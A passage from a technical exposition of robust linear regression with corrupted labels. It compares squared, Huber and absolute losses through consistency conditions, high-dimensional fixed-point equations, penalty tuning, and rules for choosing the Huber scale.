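Setting c = 1 in the balance of pushes makes the residual of a clean label pure noise, unrelated to y*, so its average push is zero for any loss. The average push of a corrupted label is (β − 1)E[ψ′], so an unbiased fit requires either β = 1 or an average ψ′ of zero over the corrupted residuals. Under a convex loss, ψ never decreases, so ψ′ is never negative, and it is positive somewhere unless the loss is a straight line. Gaussian residuals reach every value, so the average is positive. Every convex loss is therefore biased for the clean function when β differs from 1. This argument does not apply to Tukey's loss, which is not convex and whose score function falls back to zero for large residuals.

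*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* gives a similar result for estimating a single constant. If a fixed share of the observations, less than half, is corrupted and lies just above the largest uncorrupted one, the median and the Huber estimate stay bounded but do not converge to the true value. Statisticians who call these estimators robust usually mean that they stay bounded, which does not imply that they converge to the true value.

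In the two-Gaussian model, the data still contain the information that the robust fit misses, since the Bayes-optimal error goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal method uses each label together with its input to weigh the chance that the label came from the corrupting process. A function of the residual alone cannot do this in the same way. Vilucchio and colleagues compute the Bayes-optimal estimate efficiently with a message-passing algorithm, but the algorithm needs the exact noise model.

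*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes clean Gaussian inputs but lets the corrupted labels follow any distribution, including one that depends on the input. Misfiled labels are one case. In the worst case, the distance between the weights of an absolute-loss fit and the true weights is of the order σ(√(d/n) + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the clean noise. The σε term does not shrink as n grows.

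For a single input, a simple way to reduce the bias is to discard all examples with |x| below some threshold t and fit the absolute loss to the rest. At a large |x|, a small change in the slope moves the prediction a long way, so the pull of clean labels toward the true slope grows like x², while the pull of a corrupted label away from it grows only like |x|. The bias therefore shrinks like 1/t. As the data grow, t can grow too, but only slowly, because large Gaussian inputs are rare. With t = √log n, the error is of the order σ/√log n, so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by a factor of only 1.4.

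With many inputs, the corresponding estimator has to search over all directions, which is not feasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on an error of order σε. They prove that statistical-query algorithms, a broad class of methods, would need exponentially many queries or exponentially fine precision to do so, and they prove a similar barrier for methods based on low-degree polynomials. An analyst who can assume nothing about the corrupted labels probably has to accept a bias of order σε.

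### Predicting corrupted labels

The squared loss has the largest clean-function error in the first table and no excess corrupted-test error. A fit that converges to cw* has an excess of

(c − [1 − ε(1 − β)])²,

and the value in square brackets, which we can call the target slope, is exactly the limiting slope of the squared loss. This is no coincidence, because least squares minimises the training version of the corrupted-test error. With a fixed penalty, its excess falls in proportion to 1/α, and in the example it is about 2.41/α.

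The robust losses end up above the target of 0.70 because they partly ignore the corrupted labels, which the corrupted test then includes. A ridge penalty can correct this. With a penalty, the equation for c becomes

(1 − ε)(1 − c)P_IN − ε(c − β)P_OUT = (λ/α)c.

A fixed λ has no effect in the limit, because the summed loss grows with the number of examples and the penalty does not. λ has to grow in proportion to α to change c. In the example, λ = 0.099α lowers the Huber fit with a = 1 to 0.70, and λ = 0.127α does the same for the absolute loss.

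Suppose an analyst who wants the clean function fits the absolute loss and chooses λ the usual way, on held-out data with the same corruption. With enough data, this procedure selects the penalty that shrinks the fit from 0.846 to 0.70. The clean-function error rises from 0.024 to 0.09, the same as for least squares, so tuning removes the whole benefit of the robust loss.

A penalty with λ ≥ 0 can only lower c. The left side of the equation is the average push on the fit, which falls as c rises because the loss is convex. Without a penalty, the push is zero at the fitted c. A positive λ requires a positive push, and therefore a smaller c. So a penalty can bring a robust fit to the target slope if the unpenalized slope is above the target, but not if it is below.

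### When robust fits fall below the target

Vilucchio and colleagues' second example has ε = 0.6, β = 0, Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 0.5, so the corrupting process supplies most of the labels, and those labels are less noisy than the rest. The target slope is 0.4.

| Loss, no penalty | Limiting slope c | Clean-function error | Excess corrupted-test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0 |
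| Huber, a = 1 | 0.331 | 0.447 | 0.005 |
| Absolute | 0.294 | 0.498 | 0.011 |

A robust loss gives more weight to labels that cluster tightly around the fit, and here most of those are corrupted. Outliers make up 67 per cent of the labels near the Huber fit, compared with 60 per cent of the data. Both robust fits are worse than least squares on both tests. Any positive penalty would shrink them further, so none helps on either test. In the simulations, the excess errors of the absolute loss and of the Huber loss with a = 1 level off above zero, while those of the squared loss and of a Huber loss with a tuned scale fall together towards zero.

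The boundary between the two examples has a simple formula. Place the fit exactly at the target slope, and ask which way the labels push it. There, 1 − c equals ε(1 − β) and c − β equals (1 − ε)(1 − β), so the average push is

ε(1 − ε)(1 − β)(P_IN − P_OUT).

If β is below 1, this is positive or zero when P_IN ≥ P_OUT. Since a narrower Gaussian has more of its mass within a, the condition means that s_IN² ≤ s_OUT², or

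Δ_IN + ε²(1 − β)² ≤ Δ_OUT + (1 − ε)²(1 − β)².

The difference between ε² and (1 − ε)² is 2ε − 1, which gives

Δ_OUT − Δ_IN ≥ (1 − β)²(2ε − 1).

The condition does not depend on the Huber scale, so it is the same for every fixed a and for the absolute loss. It holds in the first example, where the left side is 4 and the right side is −0.4, and fails in the second, where they are −0.5 and 0.2. When the two sides are equal, the slopes fitted without a penalty converge to the target slope for all the losses.

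For β below 1, the same inequality determines which loss has the smaller bias for the clean function. A robust fit is closer to 1 than the least-squares fit if it is above the target, and further away if it is below. If outliers are a minority, the right side is negative, so a robust loss has the smaller bias whenever the corrupted labels are at least as noisy as the clean ones. Misfiled labels always satisfy the inequality, because the left side is then 1 and the right side is at most 1.

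Filling in missing labels with the population average, a common way of handling missing data, can violate the condition. The filled-in labels have β = 0 and Δ_OUT = 0, and with Δ_IN = 1 the condition fails for every ε above zero. At ε = 0.3, least squares gives a slope of 0.70, the Huber loss with a = 1 gives 0.63, and the absolute loss gives 0.53. The absolute loss has a clean-function error of 0.225, two and a half times that of least squares. The filled-in labels never look like outliers, and for inputs with predictions near the average they fit better than most real labels do.

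For β above 1 the inequality reverses, because the corrupted labels raise the slope. In the first section's example of temperature changes in Fahrenheit degrees, β = 1.8, Δ_IN = 1, Δ_OUT = 1.8² = 3.24 and ε = 0.3. Least squares reaches the target slope of 1.24, while the absolute loss gives a slope of about 1.15. The lower slope is a better estimate of the clean function, but a positive penalty cannot raise it to 1.24.

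### The consistency theorem

Vilucchio and colleagues collect these results in one theorem about consistency, which means, as before, reaching the Bayes-optimal error with unlimited data. The penalty must not be negative. The theorem has four parts:

- **Direction.** For all three losses, the fitted weights point in the true direction in the limit, for every λ and every a.
- **Corrupted test, squared loss and Huber loss with the best scale.** Both are consistent for all outlier fractions, slopes and variances, with any fixed positive λ.
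- **Corrupted test, absolute loss and Huber loss with a fixed scale.** With the best λ, they are consistent if and only if Δ_OUT − Δ_IN ≥ (1 − β)²(2ε − 1) for β below 1, or Δ_OUT − Δ_IN ≤ (1 − β)²(2ε − 1) for β above 1.
- **Clean function.** With the best λ, all three losses are consistent if and only if β is above 1.

The second part holds for the Huber loss because the user may let a grow without limit, which turns the Huber loss into the squared loss. When λ and a are fixed, the Huber fit generally misses the target (see the first table).

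For the fourth part, set c = 1 in the equation with the penalty. The term for the clean labels vanishes, and what remains is

λ/α = ε(β − 1)P_OUT.

The required penalty is positive when β is above 1, so a user can apply it. For the squared loss on the Fahrenheit data, the penalty is λ = 0.24α, which shrinks the slope from 1.24 to 1. When β is below 1, the required penalty is negative, and the theorem excludes negative penalties.

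The exact condition for the clean function is β ≥ 1. The wording "if and only if β is above 1" leaves out β = 1, where the corrupted labels are only noisier. When β = 1, the equation gives λ/α = 0, which is allowed, and c = 1 for every loss, so all three losses are consistent on both tests. The symmetry argument in the previous section also implies this.

Whenever one of these fits is consistent, its error falls at the rate 1/α, like that of the Bayes-optimal method, though Vilucchio and colleagues expect the constant in front of 1/α to be larger in general. At moderate α, however, a biased fit with little variance can beat an unbiased one.

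### Negative penalties

A negative λ rewards long weights and so stretches the fit. For the squared loss this is safe within limits. The summed squared loss is a bowl whose curvature, in the flattest direction, is (√α − 1)² for α above 1. Adding a negative penalty keeps the bowl shape as long as

λ > −(√α − 1)².

At α = 100 the limit is −81. In the example with 30 per cent unrelated labels, raising the slope from 0.70 to 1 requires λ = −0.3α = −30, which is well within that limit. In general the required penalty is −ε(1 − β)α, and for large α the limit approaches −α. Least squares with this penalty can therefore always recover the clean function if β is at least zero, some labels are clean, and there are enough examples per weight. The stretching also increases the random error of the fit, by a factor of about two in this example.

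Unlike the squared loss, the summed Huber and absolute losses grow only in proportion to the length of the weights, while a negative penalty falls with the square of the length. For very long weights the penalty outweighs the loss, so the total goes to minus infinity even if λ is only slightly negative, and the problem has no global minimum.

The training loss may still have a useful local minimum. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, calculated the lowest training loss for each length of the weights. For slightly negative λ, the curve dips at a moderate length, rises over a hill, and then keeps falling. The dip is the continuation of the ordinary minimum, and it disappears when λ falls below a critical value. In their runs with 1,000 weights, gradient descent on the Huber loss settled in the dip when it started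 from short weights and diverged when it started beyond the hill.

In the 30 per cent example with a = 1, the equation for c shows that the Huber loss needs λ = −0.095α to reach c = 1, which is much smaller in magnitude than the value the squared loss needs. With unlimited data, the curve has a local minimum at that point and a local maximum at about eight times the true weights, so a search that starts from zero would be unlikely to pass the maximum.

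A negative penalty removes the restriction to λ ≥ 0, but the user still has to know which negative value to choose, and the corrupted data favour the target slope instead of 1.

### Rescaling the fit

Since the fitted weights have the right direction, multiplying them by 1/c repairs the fit. A user can instead divide the training labels by c before fitting, but must then also divide the Huber scale by c or, for the absolute loss, multiply λ by c.

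For the corrupted test, the factor is easy to find by holding out some of the data and choosing the multiple of the fitted predictions that has the lowest mean squared error there. This works even where no λ ≥ 0 does. In the second example, it scales the absolute-loss fit up from 0.294 to 0.4.

The same procedure on the same held-out data gives the wrong factor for recovering the clean function. It would multiply the absolute-loss fit in the first example by 0.70/0.846 = 0.83, when the right factor is 1/0.846 = 1.18. Measuring the held-out error by absolute instead of squared differences does not help. The procedure would then choose a factor of 1, leaving the slope at 0.846, because the corrupted held-out labels bias the choice of factor exactly as the corrupted training labels biased the fit.

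Vilucchio and colleagues give two remedies. One is to rescale the fit to the true length of w*, which requires knowing that length or, equivalently, the variance of the noiseless labels y*. We cannot read this variance directly from the corrupted labels. In the first example, the corrupted labels have a variance of 2.9, and only 0.7 of it comes from the signal in the clean labels.

The other way is to use a validation set without outliers, which can be small because it is used to estimate only one number. Suppose the training data are unlimited, so that the direction is exact, and the user has m clean validation labels with noise variance Δ_IN. Regressing these labels on the fitted predictions gives a correction factor that leaves an average clean-function error of about Δ_IN/m. With Δ_IN = 1, a hundred clean labels give an error of about 0.01. Without the correction, the error is 0.024 for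 the absolute loss and 0.09 for least squares. The corrected error is the same whichever loss produced the fit, so with a few dozen clean labels and a very large corrupted training set, the choice of loss no longer affects the bias.

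## When the best Huber loss is the squared loss

With unlimited data, a fit to corrupted labels has the right direction, and only its length can be wrong. At a finite sample ratio α, the direction is wrong too, so a good loss must limit both errors. Vilucchio and colleagues derived equations for both test errors at any α. For some outlier fractions and variances, the Huber scale that best predicts new corrupted labels is infinite, which makes the best Huber loss the squared loss.

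### Two numbers that describe a fit

Call the fitted weights ŵ. Both test errors depend on only two numbers: the overlap m = w*·ŵ/d and the squared length q = ‖ŵ‖²/d. A perfect fit has m = q = 1. Write Γ for the target slope 1 − ε(1 − β), the multiple of the true weights that best predicts corrupted labels. Then

- clean-function error = 1 − 2m + q = (1 − m)² + (q − m²),
- excess corrupted-test error = Γ² − 2Γm + q = (Γ − m)² + (q − m²).

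The term q − m² is the squared length of the part of ŵ at right angles to w*. It measures random scatter and counts equally in both errors. The errors differ only in the best overlap, which is 1 for the clean function and Γ for corrupted labels.

For β = 0, the constant in the excess error is (1 − ε)². Both versions of the paper print 1 − ε, which contradicts the paper's definition of excess error and would add ε(1 − ε) to every value. At ε = 0.3 the addition is 0.21, more than the entire excess error of a well-tuned fit in the examples below.

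### The fixed-point equations

Leave one example out, fit the model to the rest, and call the residual of the omitted example r₀. The model has never seen this label, so r₀ behaves like a residual on test data. It is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

- ζ_IN = Δ_IN + 1 − 2m + q for a clean label,
- ζ_OUT = Δ_OUT + β² − 2βm + q for a corrupted one.

Putting the example back into the training data moves the prediction towards its label by Σ per unit of pull. The training residual r therefore solves r = r₀ − Σψ(r), where r₀ is the held-out residual and ψ(r) is the pull. For the squared loss, this gives r = r₀/(1 + Σ). For the Huber loss, the pull is r₀/(1 + Σ) until |r₀| reaches a(1 + Σ), which is slightly larger than a, and is capped at a or −a beyond that.

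In this section P_IN and P_OUT are the probabilities that a clean or a corrupted held-out residual lies within a(1 + Σ). Three equations add up the effects of all the labels, per weight:

- m̂ = α[(1 − ε)P_IN + βεP_OUT]/(1 + Σ)
- Σ̂ = α[(1 − ε)P_IN + εP_OUT]/(1 + Σ)
- q̂ = α × the average squared pull

The first is the systematic pull towards the true weights, to which corrupted labels contribute in proportion to β. Σ̂ is the stiffness that the labels give the fit, and labels beyond the cap add nothing to it. The random pull q̂ comes from noise in the labels and from errors in the fit itself. For the squared loss, both probabilities are 1 and the average squared pull is the corrupted-test error divided by (1 + Σ)². For the Huber loss, write k = a(1 + Σ) for the cap. A group of labels with residual variance ζ then has an average squared pull of

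{ζ[P − 2uφ(u)] + k²(1 − P)}/(1 + Σ)², with u = k/√ζ,

where P is that group's probability and φ is the standard normal density.

The other three equations are the same for every loss. They set the pulls against the combined stiffness of the labels and the ridge penalty:

m = m̂/(λ + Σ̂), q = (m̂² + q̂)/(λ + Σ̂)², Σ = 1/(λ + Σ̂).

A stiffer fit moves less under the systematic pull, under the random pull, and when a single label is put back. The same six equations hold for the absolute loss, with Σ in place of 1 + Σ and a cap at |r₀| = Σ.

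Each of the six unknowns depends on others, so Vilucchio and colleagues solve the equations by iteration. They start from random values. At each step they compute new values and move 70 to 90 per cent of the way towards them, stopping when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁹. They then use a standard search to find the best λ and a.

As α grows, Σ goes to zero and the equations reduce to the one for the limiting slope. Without a penalty, they also give a scatter q − m² equal to V/α, where V is the earlier variance formula applied to held-out residuals instead of pure noise. These residuals are more spread out than the noise because the fit is imperfect. The same inflation of the effective variance appears in *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity*, again with the number of weights comparable to the number of examples.

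The equations have been proved for the three convex losses. Vilucchio and colleagues derive them from a general result that Bruno Loureiro and colleagues published in 2022, by working out the pulls for each loss. Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for the Bayes-optimal error in 2019. Gordon's min-max theorem, an important tool in this field, compares a problem containing a large random table of inputs with a simpler one containing only two random vectors. In their 2025 paper on non-convex losses, Vilucchio and colleagues use it to show that the training loss cannot fall below a certain value. They then construct a message-passing algorithm that reaches that value if a stability condition holds. Their theorem covers each fixed choice of loss and penalty. They do not prove that the formulas remain valid after tuning, which they leave to later work, and rely for now on the close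 agreement with simulations.

### The squared loss in closed form

For the squared loss, the equations for Σ and Σ̂ do not involve the other unknowns and combine into a quadratic:

λΣ² + (λ + α − 1)Σ − 1 = 0.

Let h = λΣ, the fraction by which the penalty shrinks the fit, so that m = Γ(1 − h). Let E₀ be the lowest corrupted-test error reachable with unlimited data, ε(1 − ε)(1 − β)² + (1 − ε)Δ_IN + εΔ_OUT. Solving for q then gives

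corrupted-test error = (E₀ + Γ²h²) / (1 − (1 − h)²/α).

The numerator contains the unavoidable error and the error that shrinking adds, and the denominator contains the scatter, which shrinking reduces. This is a shorter form of the solution in the paper. The paper's printed error formula leaves out the average noise variance. The best penalty is λ = E₀/Γ², the ratio of noise to signal, and at that penalty the excess error is Γ²h.

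For the earlier example with ε = 0.3, β = 0, Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 5, and ten examples per weight, we get E₀ = 2.41 and Γ = 0.7, so the best penalty is 2.41/0.49 = 4.92. The quadratic gives Σ = 0.070 and h = 0.345. The overlap is 0.7 × 0.655 = 0.459, and the excess error is 0.49 × 0.345 = 0.169.

| Penalty λ | Overlap m | Squared length q | Excess corrupted-test error | Clean-function error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
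| 0 | 0.700 | 0.758 | 0.268 | 0.358 |
| 0.94, best for the clean function | 0.635 | 0.619 | 0.220 | 0.350 |
| 4.92, best for corrupted labels | 0.459 | 0.321 | 0.169 | 0.404 |

Validation on corrupted data leads to a penalty five times as large as validation on clean data would. This penalty cuts the excess corrupted-test error by more than a third relative to no penalty, but it raises the clean-function error.

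### The ratio that separates the losses

For given values of m̂ and q̂, the total stiffness that minimises the excess error leaves

excess corrupted-test error = Γ²/(1 + m̂²/q̂).

This is exact for the squared loss with the best λ. For the other two losses, changing the penalty also slightly changes m̂ and q̂, which causes an error of less than 0.001 in the cases below. A loss is therefore better when its ratio of systematic to random pull is larger.

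The Bayes-optimal error has the same form. Its ratio, q̂_b, is α times the average information that one label carries about its noiseless value, given the optimal prediction from the other labels. Computing it requires a numerical integral, but there are only two unknowns to solve for.

### The effect of the outlier fraction

Vilucchio and colleagues plotted the excess corrupted-test error against ε for α = 10, β = 0, Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 5. The excess is the corrupted-test error minus the error of the ideal weights Γw* on the same test labels. They tuned λ for every loss, and a for the Huber loss, to minimise the corrupted-test error. Their simulations used 200 weights, and hence 2,000 examples, and averaged over 1,000 runs. Solving the equations at four of these values of ε gives the following results.

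| Outlier fraction ε | Squared | Absolute | Huber, best a | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.146 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 0.3 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.108 |
| 0.6 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

Without outliers, the squared loss with λ = Δ_IN is not just good but optimal. The noise and the true weights are both Gaussian, so the probability of a weight vector given the training data is proportional to

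exp(−[sum of r²/2 + (Δ_IN/2)‖w‖²]/Δ_IN).

The expression in square brackets is the summed squared loss with ridge penalty Δ_IN, and the weight vector that minimises it is the most probable one. Because the distribution is Gaussian, this vector is also the mean, which is the Bayes-optimal estimate. The best Huber loss therefore has to match the squared loss here, so its best scale is infinite. The absolute loss gives an excess error almost 50 per cent higher than the squared loss does.

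For a small outlier fraction, Vilucchio and colleagues expand the squared-loss error in powers of ε. The best penalty is

λ = Δ_IN + ε[(1 − β)² + Δ_OUT − Δ_IN + 2(1 − β)Δ_IN] + terms in ε²,

which is 1 + 7ε in this example, and the excess error is about 0.099 + 0.42ε. One per cent of outliers therefore raises it only to 0.103. (The coefficient of ε in the paper's formula for the full corrupted-test error omits Δ_OUT − Δ_IN.)

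The squared loss is nearly optimal here because the outliers are both rare and mild. If the outlier variance is 100 instead of 5, one per cent of outliers raises the squared-loss error to 0.178, while the tuned Huber loss gives 0.103. For the squared loss to be nearly optimal, εΔ_OUT has to be small compared with Δ_IN, and a small ε alone does not guarantee that.

At large ε, all the errors in the table fall, although the data are getting worse. When most labels are unrelated to the input, the best prediction is close to zero, and a model that always predicts zero has an excess error of only (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.9 the tuned squared loss has an excess of 0.010, with a penalty of 469 and an overlap of 0.002. It scores well on the corrupted test because it predicts close to zero, but its clean-function error is 0.996, compared with 1 for a model that has learned nothing.

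### The effect of the outlier variance

In a second plot, the outlier fraction stays at 0.3 and the outlier variance changes. The other settings are the same.

| Outlier variance | Squared | Absolute | Huber, best a | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.142 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0.292 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.098 |
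| 100 | 0.424 | 0.145 | 0.132 | 0.086 |

The squared-loss error approaches 0.49, the error from always predicting zero, because the best penalty grows with the noise and shrinks the fit toward zero. The absolute-loss error hardly changes. Under this loss, nearly every label pulls on the fit with strength 1, and when β = 0 only clean labels contribute a systematic pull, so the outlier variance has almost no effect on the ratio m̂²/q̂.

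The Bayes-optimal error rises and then falls as the outlier variance grows, because extreme outliers are easier to tell from clean labels than moderate ones. If the variance were infinite, the optimal method could discard every corrupted label and would reach an error of 0.069, the error from seven clean examples per weight.

The Huber and squared losses have the same error at the top of the table. As the outlier variance falls, the best scale a in the plot grows and diverges at a finite variance. Vilucchio and colleagues estimate this variance to be about Δ_IN, and they find a similar transition in a regression on image data.

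With β = 0, the transition occurs when the held-out residuals of corrupted labels become wider than those of clean ones in the tuned squared-loss fit. If they are no wider (ζ_OUT ≤ ζ_IN), a cap affects at least as large a share of the clean labels as of the corrupted ones. The residuals within each group are Gaussian, and capping Gaussian residuals always reduces the systematic pull by more than it reduces the random pull, so every finite a lowers m̂²/q̂. If the corrupted residuals are wider, almost all residuals beyond a very large cap are corrupted. Capping those reduces the random pull without reducing the systematic pull, so some finite a is better than the squared loss.

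The boundary is at ζ_OUT = ζ_IN, which for β = 0 means

Δ_OUT − Δ_IN = 1 − 2m,

where m is the overlap of the tuned squared-loss fit. At ε = 0.3 and Δ_IN = 1, the critical outlier variance is 1.70 for α = 1, 0.89 for α = 10 and 0.63 for α = 100. With unlimited data m tends to 1 − ε, so the boundary tends to 2ε − 1, the consistency threshold for robust losses, and the critical variance to 0.60. Just above the boundary the gain is negligible. At an outlier variance of 1, the Huber and squared errors agree to three decimals.

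The Huber loss always helps with misfiled labels, because their variance exceeds that of the clean noise by 1, and 1 − 2m is below 1 for any fit that has learned something. The gain can be small, though. With 10 per cent of labels misfiled, Δ_IN = 1 and α = 10, the tuned Huber loss lowers the excess error from 0.112 to 0.108. When labels are filled in with the population average (Δ_OUT = 0), m would have to exceed 1 for the Huber loss to help, whatever the value of ε, so the squared loss is the best member of the Huber family if the goal is to predict more labels of that kind.

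The two losses can coincide in this way only because the corrupted labels have lost part of the signal. When β = 1, both kinds of label are centred on the true function, and the mixture of two noise variances has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Some finite a then improves on the squared loss whenever the two variances differ, if only by a little.

### Where the Huber loss gains most

The published version of the paper maps the Huber loss's gain over the squared loss for outlier fractions from 0.001 to 1 and outlier variances from 1 to 100, again with β = 0 and both losses tuned to the corrupted test. The gain is largest when the outlier variance is large and the outlier fraction is intermediate. Very rare outliers do little damage to the squared-loss fit, and when outliers are very common, every tuned fit is close to zero, so the choice of loss makes little difference.

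The largest gain on the maps is roughly 0.02 at α = 0.1, 0.18 at α = 1, 0.36 at α = 10 and 0.18 at α = 100. A model trained with either loss learns almost nothing from very few examples and comes close to the lowest achievable error with very many.

Vilucchio and colleagues conclude from a similar plot that for rare and very noisy outliers the Huber loss becomes less advantageous as the number of samples grows. This is their reading of a plot of differences between errors, and they do not prove it. The equations support it only for the absolute size of the gain. Suppose 1 per cent of labels are outliers with variance 100:

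| Examples per weight α | Squared | Huber, best a | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.103 | 0.075 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0104 | 0.0094 | 1.9 |

The difference shrinks to an eighth because both errors shrink. The Huber loss's relative advantage grows slightly, and the squared loss would need nearly twice as many examples to match it. At α = 100 both losses could be good enough for someone who needs a fixed accuracy, so the choice may not matter to them, but someone for whom labels are expensive should still prefer the Huber loss.

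### Why a gap to the Bayes-optimal error remains

In the plots, none of the three losses reaches the Bayes-optimal error at any outlier fraction strictly between 0 and 1. For β = 0, this is again mainly because a loss uses only the residual.

When 30 per cent of the labels are outliers with a variance of 5 and α = 10, clean labels have a variance of about 1.22 around the optimal prediction, and corrupted labels have a variance of 5 around zero. A label of 4 with a prediction of 2 and a label of 0 with a prediction of −2 both have a residual of 2. By Bayes' rule, the label of 4 has about an 82 per cent probability of being clean, since few corrupted labels are that large, while the label of 0 has a probability of only 48 per cent. The optimal method gives the label of 4 much more weight, but any loss that depends only on the residual treats the two alike.

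When corrupted labels keep the whole signal, they scatter around the same value as the clean ones, so the residual contains all the information about whether a label is clean. The Huber loss should then come closer to the optimum, and it did in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues, 2023). The paper contaminated Gaussian label noise with heavy-tailed noise around the true value, and compared the theory with simulations of 1,000 weights. With both λ and a tuned, the Huber loss was at or very near the Bayes-optimal clean-function error at every level of contamination, even when the noise had infinite variance. With a small fixed penalty, it fell short of the optimum even when a was tuned. The classical theory of the Huber loss has no penalty, so it does not predict this.

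Adomaityte and colleagues also held the variance of the contaminating noise at 1, equal to that of the Gaussian noise, and found that the error of the tuned Huber loss fell as the contamination increased. This happens because, at equal variance, heavy-tailed noise has more values close to zero than Gaussian noise does, and a robust loss can benefit from them. The squared loss cannot, because its error depends on the noise only through the variance.

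Part of the remaining gap comes from convexity, because a label that is almost certainly wrong still pulls on the fit with full strength a under the Huber loss but not at all under Tukey's loss. In a Gaussian contamination example with tuned parameters, Vilucchio and colleagues found a lower clean-function error for Tukey's loss than for the Huber and squared losses. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (2026) also uses fixed-point equations to analyze regression with Tukey's loss. With this loss, the training loss can have several local minima, so a search may end in a poor one.

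## Choosing the Huber scale

The equations for the best scale a in the previous section contain the outlier fraction, the outlier slope and both noise variances. A user rarely knows any of these, so they have to set a from the data or by a rule of thumb. The best value also depends on which of the two test errors the user cares about.

### What a wrong scale does

In this example, 30 per cent of the labels are again unrelated to the input, with Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 5, but there are now 100 examples per weight and no ridge penalty. With this much data, the clean-function error is about (1 − c)² + V/α, where c is the limiting slope and V is the variance formula applied to the residuals around the fit. The same formula gives the excess corrupted-test error if the 1 is replaced by the target slope of 0.7.

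| Huber scale a | Slope c | Scatter V/α | Clean-function error | Excess corrupted-test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (absolute loss) | 0.846 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.842 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.027 |
| 3.5 | 0.730 | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.023 |
| infinite (squared loss) | 0.700 | 0.024 | 0.114 | 0.024 |

When a is too small, nearly every label affects the fit equally, so the fit doesn't use how far off the ordinary labels are and scatters more. When a is too large, the outliers affect the fit almost as much as under the squared loss, which increases the scatter and lowers the slope towards 0.7. The scatter alone is lowest when a is slightly above 1.

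The clean-function error is lowest near a = 0.5, and the excess corrupted-test error is lowest near a = 3.5. A user who wants the clean function but uses a = 3.5 gets about twice the lowest clean-function error. Choosing too small a scale raises this error much less here, as any scale between 0 and 1 keeps it within about 7 per cent of the lowest.

### A multiple of the noise level

Since a has the units of the label, the classical rule ties it to an estimate σ̂ of the clean labels' standard deviation:

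a = 1.345 σ̂, with σ̂ = (median of |rᵢ − median r|) / 0.6745.

The median in the numerator is the median absolute deviation. Half of all Gaussian noise lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, so dividing the median absolute deviation by 0.6745 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The rule amounts to setting a to twice the median absolute deviation. In regression, the residuals come from an initial robust fit, often with the absolute loss, and the user can alternate between updating σ̂ and refitting.

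The surveyor's ten numbers, one of which was mistyped as 100, have a median absolute deviation of 0.25. This gives σ̂ = 0.37, a = 0.50 and a fitted length of 10.06. The mistyped number inflates the ordinary standard deviation to 28.5. Multiplying that by 1.345 gives a = 38 and a fitted length of 14.3, so using a non-robust scale removes most of the Huber loss's protection.

If the clean noise is Gaussian and σ̂ is accurate, the rule guarantees 95 per cent efficiency on clean data and limits the pull of every outlier. Outliers can make σ̂ arbitrarily large only if they make up half the data, but smaller fractions still bias it upwards. When 10 per cent of the labels are far from the rest, σ̂ is about 13 per cent too large, and at 30 per cent the error is 58 per cent. The rule therefore raises the Huber scale as outliers become more common, when the minimax choice would be to lower it.

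### Estimating the scale together with the fit

A user might try to minimise the average of ℓ(rᵢ/σ) over the weights and σ at once, where ℓ is the Huber loss with its scale fixed at 1.345. This fails because a huge σ makes every loss almost zero. Huber's remedy, which Loh (2018), in *Scale calibration for high-dimensional robust regression*, describes, multiplies the loss by σ and adds a charge for σ itself:

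minimise the average of σ ℓ(rᵢ/σ), plus Aσ.

This function is convex in the weights and σ jointly, so it has no false minima. Setting its derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

average of ψ(rᵢ/σ)² = 2A.

The method picks the σ at which the standardised residuals, capped at 1.345, have a prescribed mean square. For Gaussian noise that mean square is 0.710, so A = 0.355. For the surveyor's numbers, the method gives σ = 0.34, a = 0.46 and a fit of 10.05, close to the result from the median absolute deviation.

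Loh objects that the right A depends on the noise distribution, which the user doesn't know. This is a mild problem with symmetric noise, because every scale gives an unbiased fit and a wrong A only reduces efficiency somewhat. The method also tolerates fewer outliers than the median absolute deviation. Each distant outlier contributes 1.345² = 1.81 to the mean square, so once outliers exceed 0.710/1.81, or 39 per cent, of the data, σ has to grow with their distance.

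### Lepski's method

Loh's own proposal avoids estimating the noise level. It applies to regression with very many weights, only k of them nonzero, and penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise must be symmetric and independent of the inputs, with finite variance σ*².

The method rests on an error bound that holds for every sufficiently large scale. If a ≥ 3σ*, then with high probability the distance between the fitted and the true weights is at most

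C a √(k log d / n),

where C is a constant that depends on the inputs. The bound grows in proportion to a, so the user wants the smallest scale for which it holds, which would be 3σ* if σ* were known.

Oleg Lepski's general technique finds a nearly equivalent scale by comparing fits:

1. List candidate noise levels σ₁, σ₂, …, each twice the one before, from a safe lower limit to a safe upper limit.
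2. Fit the model once for each candidate, with a = 3σⱼ.
3. Choose the smallest σⱼ whose fit lies within 6Cσᵢ√(k log d / n) of the fit for every larger candidate σᵢ.

If the scales of two fits are both large enough, both fits are close to the truth and therefore to each other. So if a fit differs from those at larger scales by more than the bound allows, its scale must be too small. Loh adds a similar comparison of the summed absolute differences between weights, and proves that the error of the chosen fit is at most 18Cσ*√(k log d / n), six times the bound for a user who knows σ*.

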